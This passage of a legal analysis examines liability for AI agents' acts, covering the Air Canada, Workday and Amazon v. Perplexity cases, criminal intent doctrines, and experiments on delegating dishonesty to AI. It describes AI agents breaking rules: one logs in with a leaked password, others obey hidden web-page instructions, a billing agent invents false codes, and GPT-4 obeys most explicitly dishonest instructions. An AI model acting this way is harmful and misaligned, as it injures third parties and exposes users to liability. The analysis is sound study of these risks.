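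Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called a "remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the claimant, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one part less than another. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

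Rivers treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's own, so he did not need agency law. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make those words accurate. A customer who bought one of the furniture retailer's "oak" tables could make the same argument against the retailer. But other courts do not have to follow the decision, and it gives little guidance on what reasonable care would have required. A company that could show thorough testing might do better than Air Canada, which offered almost no evidence about its chatbot.

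In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let Derek Mobley pursue a claim that Workday, a software company, was the legal agent of employers that used its screening software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers after applying for more than a hundred jobs with them and getting none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

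US law forbids discrimination by employers and by "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claim against Workday proceed on this basis, because he alleged that employers had handed Workday one of their traditional tasks, deciding which applicants to reject. She distinguished this from the use of simple tools such as spreadsheets, which only apply the employer's own choices, and saw no good reason to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it. In May 2025 she allowed older applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated.

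The legal agent in Mobley's case is Workday, a company that can agree to things and pay damages, and the software is the tool it uses to do the job. Courts can therefore avoid the Restatement's objection, since a vendor can be a legal agent even though its program can't. This approach works best when the vendor runs a service for its customers and worst when it only sells them a program.

### Perplexity's shopping assistant

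The leading American case on whose act it is when an AI agent browses the web concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit), describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant follows them in the user's own browser.

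The blog Educated Guesswork explains that Perplexity's Comet Assistant uses the same links and buttons as a human customer, so it can work on a website without the site's cooperation. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. After the launch, Comet did not send a "user-agent string", a line of identifying text, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the AI agent. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". It sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian statute.

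To win a CFAA claim of this type, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do
- obtained information by doing so
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, though she had called it a close question. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to block Comet, which put Amazon's losses well above $5,000. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity's AI agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there.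 Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

### Why the Ninth Circuit held that the user did it

On 4 August 2026 a panel of three judges cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

Judge Smith's opinion begins with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's servers. The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. For this the panel relied on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital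 rights group and several allies filed in support of Perplexity. The panel concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, and that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that combined people's social media contacts, and it caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. But the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. The new panel gave this as one reason the case before it was different.

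The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires courts to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same in a civil case, so a broad reading in Amazon's favour would also have widened a federal crime. If Perplexity's access was a crime, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalise people who use an assistant to shop.

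The result seems right for an ordinary shopper, but the argument about servers would also apply to a hacker who takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to attack a bank. His own machine never connects to the bank, yet he is plainly the one breaking in, so the route the data takes can't be decisive. The better distinction is that the stranger knows nothing about the attack, while the Comet user has an account, wants the lamp and has asked for it.

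The panel's reasoning on the California statute is also thin. That law covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed, which comes closer to describing a company whose servers control where the browser clicks. The panel accepted that the state's definition of access might be broader, but held that the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access.

Judge Smith limited the decision. The panel did not decide whether, on different facts, Perplexity might have enough control over the Assistant to count as entering Amazon's servers itself, or whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law (which covers civil wrongs like negligence and trespass). The panel also said that Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate what its customers do.

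### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed an earlier decision of the same court, and warned that website owners would lose the power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected the request on 10 September.

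Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The panel's ruling depended heavily on what those servers did and didn't do. If Amazon can prove that they did more, it may be able to reopen the question of control.

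Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". In Constantin's view, Amazon was now relying on contract law more than hacking law. In the notice, Amazon told customers that they were the ones breaking the agreement.

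### Does clearing the developer expose the user?

If the user is the one who accesses the website, the user is also the obvious defendant when the access is unlawful. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims under the CFAA or other laws against Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. He sees problems with either answer. If the law enforces every condition a website sets, people could incur serious liability by accident during ordinary browsing. But Amazon had made it very clear that it did not want these AI agents in its store, and website owners need some power to keep hostile visitors out.

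The panel meant to protect users and worried that Amazon's theory would make them accomplices, but under the panel's own theory they are the main actors. They are safe from liability only if their access is authorised, a question the panel didn't reach. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court asked whose technology accessed Amazon, not whether Perplexity had permission.

For most shoppers the risk of prosecution is small. An Amazon customer has permission to enter her own account, and the Ninth Circuit held in the Power Ventures case that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Amazon could cancel her account or sue her for breach of contract, though a retailer has little to gain from suing its customers. Her position would be worse if Amazon closed her account and told her to stay away, and she then had an AI agent open a new one. In Power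 Ventures, the access was unlawful because it continued after a clear refusal.

The shop owner faces more legal risk than Amazon's customers because she never had permission to enter the supplier's portal. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she accessed the portal herself, with the help of her AI agent. She could then avoid liability under the CFAA only by showing that some other element was missing, most likely that she did not access the portal intentionally.

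The ruling may also leave some victims with nobody worth suing. If an AI agent working for a student causes $2 million of damage, the legally relevant actor is the student, who has no money, and not the developer, which has money but did not "access" anything. EFF reasonably defends the ruling on the ground that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool, and the anti-hacking law is poorly suited to spreading losses because every extension of it also creates a crime. The panel left open claims under tort law, which can make a developer pay without making its customers accomplices.

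### Telling a user's act from a provider's

Goldman reads the opinion as an invitation to examine what the provider of an AI agent does for its users. On this reading, the provider becomes the actor once it crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line". He compares two older disputes that had different outcomes.

In the Cablevision case (2008), a cable company let customers record television programmes on its machines, and a federal appeals court held that the customers made the copies. The judges compared the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. They contrasted this with a shop where the customer asks an employee to make the copies, because the employee chooses to act while a machine automatically carries out a command. An AI agent is hard to place in either category because it is a machine that does what the employee used to do.

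In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that bought up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG also relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

These cases and the Ninth Circuit's opinion suggest several questions that a court might ask:

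- Whose computer contacts the website? Comet runs on the user's machine. An AI agent that browses from its provider's own servers would lose Perplexity's main argument.
- Whose account and password does it use? Comet worked inside the customer's account. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse has no visibility into them.
- Who chose the unlawful step? A user who asks for a lamp and gets a lamp has chosen the purchase. A user who asks for a price and gets a break-in has not chosen the break-in in the same way.
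- Does the provider help its users get past barriers? RMG's relay did. Amazon says that Perplexity's disguise did too, and the parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the way Comet identified itself after Amazon first managed to block it.
- Can the provider see what is happening and stop it? Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and send the instructions, so it has far more control than the maker of an ordinary browser.

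The third question separates AI agents most clearly from older software. When Safari fills in an address, the user already knows what it will type. Perplexity compared its Assistant to this in court, and Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously. The comparison weakens as an AI agent chooses more steps for itself, but that doesn't mean the provider chose them. The shop owner didn't pick the leaked password, and probably nobody at the software company did either.

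A court may therefore decide that neither of them did the act, or it may attribute the act to one of them and leave the question of choice to the rules on guilty minds. English law leans towards the second approach. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the forbidden act is causing a computer to perform any function. The person must also intend to secure access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. The owner caused a computer to perform a function when she gave the AI agent its task, so an English court could avoid deciding who "accessed" the portal and go straight to what she intended and knew.

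## When is a user guilty of a crime their agent committed?

Even if a court treats the AI agent's login as the shop owner's own act, it must still find that she had the guilty mind the crime requires to convict her. A guilty mind is easiest to establish when a person wanted to commit the crime and used AI to do it.

### AI as a criminal's instrument

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan published an indictment of three people over frauds worth about $129 million. According to the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested Jacob Soall and Sharon Hazan in Spain and Guy Sheetrit in the United Kingdom, and the United States has asked for their extradition. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. The defendants emailed a company's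 accounting department in the name of its chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. They used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call. A supposed lawyer then told the employee where to wire the money. The defendants are charged with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, and have not yet been tried.

If the allegations are true, the AI makes no difference to the defendants' guilt. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and a person can have that intent whether he imitates a chief executive with his own voice or with software. Just Security compares the AI to a human accomplice, whose help would not make the main offender any less guilty.

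The people in the alleged scheme made the important choices themselves. Prosecutors say Soall even had a handwritten script for playing the lawyer. But suppose someone tells an AI agent to "get me $1 million by pretending to be chief executives" and goes to bed. The agent, not the user, then picks the victims and invents the lies.

Under the long-standing rule of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through an innocent person counts as the perpetrator. In an English case from 1840, Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead. She gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although she had never planned for the child to do it.

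A similar US federal statute punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if she did it herself. The wording doesn't require a human to do the act, so it suits an AI agent well. The user who went to bed is guilty of fraud even if the agent's choice of victim and method surprises her.

Innocent agency attributes only the agent's act to the person using the agent, who must still have the mental state the crime requires. Michael was guilty because she wanted the baby to die. If she had sent real medicine and the child had given the baby too much, she would not have been guilty of murder. The rule therefore does not make a user guilty of a crime that her AI agent commits and she did not want.

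An outsider can be guilty of a crime that an agent commits while its user is innocent. Criminals sometimes hide instructions in a web page, hoping that a visiting AI agent will follow them and, for example, send the criminals its user's money. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) gives a military example, in which a specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that the enemy's own weapons strike hospitals. The specialist intends the deaths, while the people who deploy the weapons don't know that the system has been corrupted.

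### What the anti-hacking law requires

The shop owner's case involves computer crime, so the main American statute is the CFAA. Its closest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information. The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison, but five if the offender acted for commercial advantage, as a shop owner looking for a competitor's prices would.

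In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this offence to exclude people who enter a computer by mistake or through carelessness. The statute still uses "knowingly" elsewhere, for example in the offence of accessing a computer "knowingly and with intent to defraud".

The user must also know that the access is unauthorised. Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, notes that most laws of this type require the defendant to know about both the access and the lack of permission. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, prosecutors should not bring a case unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The shop owner would have to know that the password belonged to somebody else.

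The best precedent for a program that did more than its author wanted is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted it to go unnoticed, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. To stop others from blocking it by faking a copy, he made it install anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would check the same machine, and the copies overwhelmed thousands of computers. Morris argued that he had never intended any damage. The court upheld his conviction because the statute then in force required intent only for the access, not for the damage.

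Congress has since divided the damage offences by state of mind:

- The most serious is to send a program or command "knowingly" and cause damage "intentionally".
- The next is to access a computer intentionally, without authorisation, and cause damage recklessly.
- The least serious is to access a computer intentionally, without authorisation, and cause damage and loss in any state of mind at all.

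A user who intends her AI agent to break into a computer is responsible for any damage it does there, even if she didn't foresee it. But both lesser offences require intentional access, and no part of the CFAA punishes a person for recklessly letting software break in.

### Finding out halfway

A guilty mind counts only if it coincides with the forbidden act. In civil law, a shop owner who keeps a coffee machine that an agent ordered without authority ratifies the order, which is then treated as authorised from the beginning. Criminal law doesn't apply approval retroactively, so a user who learns of a crime only after it is over has not committed it, even if they are pleased.

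A user who learns of her agent's crime while it is still going on may be guilty from that moment. The reasoning comes from two English cases. In 1967 Vincent Fagan drove onto a policeman's foot, possibly by accident. The policeman told him to move, but Fagan switched off the engine. The court treated leaving the car there as a continuing act, which became an assault once he knew about the foot. James Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson in 1983. He had started the fire innocently, but once he knew about it he had a duty to act, for example by calling the fire brigade.

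Someone who watches her AI agent commit a crime is in a similar position to both men, because her account and instruction keep the agent running and she can normally stop it with a click. American courts disagree more about whether a person who innocently creates a danger must then deal with it, so an American prosecutor would do better to argue that the access was her own continuing act.

To be guilty, the user must have had a realistic chance to stop. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), about a drug deal in which somebody fired a gun, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an accomplice must have known about the gun early enough to walk away. A user who presses the stop button at once has a good defence, even if the button doesn't work. Morris also tried to stop his program by sending out anonymous instructions for killing it, but that was no defence because he had intended the access from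 the start.

A user can also learn from a letter that she lacks permission to use a computer. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors treat her as unauthorised once she has received and understood a clear written notice from the owner withdrawing permission. If the notice is about her AI agent and she leaves it running, she can no longer say she thought the owner didn't mind.

A person who merely sees a colleague's AI agent breaking the law generally commits no crime by staying silent, because she did not start the agent and has no duty to stop it.

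### Wilful blindness

The leading American case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. The French company SEB had an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy, and he found no problem. The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind to the patent, and treated that as equivalent to knowing about it.

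In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court set two requirements for wilful blindness, which FindLaw reproduces: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains that the court rejected the lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a "known risk". *Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Supreme Court took the idea from criminal law, and criminal courts now use its wording. Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness isn't knowledge.

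Both requirements matter for AI agents because almost everyone who uses one avoids watching it. Turning off the activity log after a worrying message is a deliberate action to avoid learning something, but being too busy to watch the agent is not. Users who see an alert and decide not to open it fall in between, and some courts would treat a conscious effort not to ask as enough to meet the requirement of deliberate action.

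### Recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Recklessness is easier to prove than wilful blindness because the prosecution doesn't have to show that the risk was probable or that the defendant deliberately avoided confirming it. It must still show that she was aware of the risk. The English rule comes from a 2003 case in which two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. They had expected the fire to go out by itself. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a person is reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable for him to take it.

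Where guilt depends on what a user was aware of, knowing that AI makes mistakes is too general. *People v. Knoller* (2007), a Californian case about dogs, shows what stronger evidence looks like. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. Just Security reports about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. Professionals had told Knoller to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court held that, for murder, she had to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life. Her murder conviction eventually stood, although she had never wanted the dogs to attack anybody.

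An AI agent with a record of thirty break-ins would put its user in much the same position, but an agent with only a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would not. Research on how often AI agents break rules may also matter, but only for users who have heard about it.

Negligence is enough for very few serious crimes, mainly ones that involve a death. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to assign billing codes and tells it to maximise income without breaking the law. The agent starts using false codes that increase what the government pays. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and the staff who failed to notice were negligent at worst. The article adds that American courts are generally unwilling to imprison people for someone else's crime if they did not direct,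 assist or know about it. Criminal law therefore has no real equivalent, for individuals, of an employer's civil liability for its staff.

An innocent user is most exposed to conviction for strict liability offences. In the United States, for example, buying the feathers of most wild birds without a permit is a federal crime, and courts have generally read the basic offence, a misdemeanour, as requiring no guilty mind. Suppose the shop owner asks her AI agent to find feathers for a window display and it orders a box of hawk feathers. If the agent counts as her tool, she has bought them herself and could in theory face up to six months in prison, although a prosecutor would be unlikely to charge her.

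### Why "natural and probable consequences" fits badly

In some American courts, a person who encourages or helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime that was a natural and probable consequence of it, even if they didn't choose the further crime.

In *People v. Luparello* (1986), a California chiropractor wanted to find a woman who had left him. He sent friends to find out where she was from a man who knew her husband, and said he wanted the information "at any cost". They got nothing on the first visit. The next evening, without Luparello, some of them lured the man outside and shot him dead. Luparello was guilty of murder because he had encouraged an assault, and a killing was a foreseeable result.

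"At any cost" is very close to "whatever it takes." In 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed applying a similar rule to the programmers and users of AI. But the rule applies only to someone who encouraged a first crime, as Luparello did, and a user who asks for a price comparison hasn't encouraged one. The rule also requires someone else to commit a second crime, as Luparello's friends did when they committed murder, and an AI agent can't be guilty of a crime.

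A deeper objection, which applies to humans as well, is that the rule convicts people of crimes that require intent because they should have foreseen them, which is only negligence. The Model Penal Code rejects the rule for this reason. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ended a comparable English rule and held that foresight is evidence of intent, not a substitute for it. California has since abolished its version for murder.

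The natural and probable consequences rule is also difficult to apply to an AI agent, which may respond differently each time to the same instruction. Prosecutors hardly need the rule when the user ordered a crime, because the CFAA already makes an intentional intruder responsible for accidental damage.

### Is the shop owner guilty of hacking?

The owner told her AI agent to get a supplier's prices, "whatever it takes", and the agent logged in with a leaked password. The verdicts below assume that a court treats the login as her act.

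A user who orders her AI agent to log in to a supplier's portal with a password she knows was leaked is guilty of the unauthorized login, because she intended the agent to enter. If the agent also wiped some of the supplier's records, she is guilty of causing that damage too.

**She saw it happen.** She is guilty if the AI agent opened or copied anything after she read the log. By then she knew about the password and wanted the prices, and she left the agent running in the portal. Her lawyer would say that she did nothing, but Fagan was convicted even though he did nothing after he switched off his engine. If the agent had already finished when she opened the log, she is not guilty of the access. Using prices she knows were stolen could still be a crime under trade secrets law.

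**She had a warning.** Another shopkeeper had told her that the product sometimes used passwords it had found. She is probably not guilty, because she knew only of a risk and *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability. She also took no step to avoid finding out, apart from not looking. The answer could change if he had told her that the product did this whenever it met a login page, and she had then switched off the log. Even then, wilful blindness replaces only knowledge, and the CFAA also requires intent. A prosecutor would have to show that she meant the AI agent to get into the portal and was blind only to how it would do so.

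**She had no warning.** She is not guilty, unless "whatever it takes" meant more than it seems to.

### Is she guilty under a recklessness offence?

The English offence in section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 works differently. It is a crime to obtain personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation that controls it, or to keep it afterwards without that consent. The only penalty is a fine. Suppose the shop is in England and the price list names the supplier's customers. If some of them are individuals trading under their own names, the AI agent copied personal data.

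The owner who ordered the login is guilty again if she knew or suspected that the list would contain people's details. The owner who saw it happen is also guilty, and the timing matters less for her, because if she found out after the AI agent had finished and kept the list anyway, she is guilty of keeping it.

The owner who was warned is at serious risk of conviction. She knew that the product sometimes used other people's passwords, and she could have told it not to or spent two minutes checking the log. Wanting to know a supplier's prices doesn't justify taking that risk. Her best defence is that she wasn't really aware of the risk, perhaps because she thought the other shopkeeper was exaggerating or that the developer had fixed the fault. If the court believes her, she was only negligent and must be acquitted. I expect most courts wouldn't believe her, because the warning was so specific.

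The owner who had no warning is not guilty. She may have been careless to give such an open instruction to software she didn't understand, but carelessness is not enough for guilt here either.

The warning therefore doesn't affect the owner's liability under the CFAA, but it could lead to her conviction under the Data Protection Act. A legislature that wants users to take more care with AI agents would achieve more by changing "intentionally" to "recklessly" in a statute than by increasing the penalties.

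### What does "whatever it takes" prove?

The phrase is evidence of what the owner intended, though it isn't a crime in itself. A prosecutor would say that it meant "break in if you have to", and a conditional intention is still an intention. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker had planned to use his gun only if a driver gave him trouble. The Supreme Court held that this plan satisfied a statute requiring an intent to kill or seriously harm.

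The difference is that Holloway had considered the violence in advance. People say "whatever it takes" about planning a wedding, and they put such phrases into instructions for AI only because they think the software will then try harder. The AI agent could also have got the prices lawfully by emailing the supplier, applying for a trade account or asking another customer.

What happened around the phrase would probably matter more than the phrase itself:

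- It is much worse for her if the AI agent had first reported that it couldn't get in without an account, and "whatever it takes" was her reply.
- It is worse if she knew that the prices were only in the portal and the supplier had already refused to give her access.
- It is better if she had also written "don't use anyone else's login", unless she ignored signs that the AI agent was doing it anyway.
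- It is better if she typed the same phrase last week when ordering envelopes.

### Proving what the user knew

Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking. The Justice Department's policy suggests three ways to prove that someone knew her access was unauthorised: technology meant to keep people out, messages telling her that she was not allowed in, and her own words or behaviour. A password page is an example of the first, but only the AI agent saw that page, not its owner. Her own words are therefore likely to be the most important evidence, and an AI agent usually keeps a record of them.

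A user's prompts show what she asked for and when. The activity log shows what the AI agent did, but it proves little about what she knew unless the records also show that she opened it. An entry such as "found credentials on a forum, logging in" is powerful evidence against a user who scrolled past it at 3:15 and typed "great, keep going" at 3:16.

Permission settings are more ambiguous evidence. A user who lets the AI agent work without asking for approval has usually done so for convenience, but turning off one specific safeguard just after it blocked a login is much more incriminating. Similarly, an alert about this website that the user had to dismiss is considerable evidence against her, while a general notice that AI can make mistakes is almost none.

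Experts might also run her instruction another 100 times. If the agent breaks in 95 times, the jury may think that her words amounted to a request for a break-in. If it breaks in only twice, the original break-in looks like an accident. This is only indirect evidence, since she could not have known either figure when she typed the instruction.

The records can also help the defence. Vasquez could not show what she had been thinking in the Uber test car, but a user who wrote "only use public sources" has evidence of their intent from before anything went wrong.

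### Are conversations with an AI private?

Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read what a defendant had asked a chatbot about his legal trouble. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's AI system Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

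In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer secret, did not cover Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges weren't confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner also had not used Claude on his lawyers' instructions. If he had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as something like a professional assisting the lawyer. For a similar reason, the documents did not qualify as work product, a protection for material that lawyers or those working for them prepare for a case.

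Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. The law firm Steptoe reports in *Public AI Use Not Privileged* that a federal court in Michigan reached a different result on work product for a plaintiff representing herself. Other judges are free to disagree with Rakoff, and they might decide the confidentiality question differently for a business product with stricter privacy terms.

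The shop owner's instructions to her AI agent would not be privileged under any view, since she was not asking for legal advice. The ruling matters for what she typed next. If she asked a chatbot at 3:20, while the agent was still copying prices, whether it is illegal to use a leaked password, the question proves that she knew about the password then.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), dates from 2 June 2026. Its section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or to further another crime while doing so. It lists the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for a criminal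 or unlawful purpose.

The order creates no new crime, which only Congress could do. It is an instruction about which cases to bring first, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as ongoing, with no deadline.

Section 4 does not mention the user's state of mind. "Employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" could describe a criminal who sends an AI agent to steal customer records but, read literally, it could also describe the shop owner who had no warning that her agent would access data unlawfully. The word "illegally" earlier in the section suggests the narrower reading, because access is a crime under the CFAA only if it is intentional. The order could not change that requirement, and it does not mention the department's policy of charging only people who knew the facts.

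An innocent user is therefore no more likely to be guilty than she was before June, though investigators may be more likely to read her prompts. Prosecutors now have orders to look for defendants like the owner who saw the log and let the AI agent continue.

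## Do people and agents break more rules when a task is delegated?

The shop owner's guilt depended largely on what she expected when she typed "whatever it takes". She may have hoped that her AI agent would break rules, or the idea may never have occurred to her. Researchers have studied both situations by measuring how often people use vague instructions to get a dishonest result and how often AI agents with a lawful goal break rules without being told to.

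### What people ask for

The most detailed work on people is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In its basic experiment, American volunteers saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every spot reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the numbers themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

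| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program copying examples | Chose honest, partly inflated or all-sixes reports for it to imitate | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

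This version had 597 participants. In a repeat with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit lets the program work out which numbers to change, and can get the extra cents while saying that they only asked for a good result. A few participants gave similarly indirect instructions in words. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

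The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as dishonest. Still, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

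A lawyer would not call the dial vague, though, because the only way to earn more than 35 cents was to report false numbers. A participant who understood the game and chose "maximize profit" therefore intended the false reports, and the dial would be a poor defence in a real fraud case. The shop owner's instruction is harder to judge because her AI agent could have got the prices lawfully, and someone who hoped it would break the law might type the same words as someone who never thought of that.

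Most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less alarming. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for a human helper and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share for explicit rules and far below that for the dial. They asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a second game, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay a 35% tax to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%, a small difference that is probably not due to chance.

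Delegation can improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group must pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss.

### Who carries out a dishonest order

Humans and machines differed much more when they had to follow the instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as helpers and paid them a bonus for following the instructions. In the die game, human helpers obeyed 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, such as one that ended "please cheat for the maximum", while the language model GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax game, humans obeyed 26% and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. Three other models also obeyed most of the time. People who wanted something dishonest done used to need a willing employee, and many employees would refuse.

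The researchers then added warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made little difference to three of the four models. A specific ban at the end of the user's message, which began "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes", worked best. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the result suggests that a careful user should write "don't use anyone else's login" instead of "act ethically".

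These games cannot show how many people would use an AI agent to commit a real fraud. At most 25 cents was at stake in the die game, nobody risked prosecution, and cheating took money only from the research budget.

### Agents with a lawful goal

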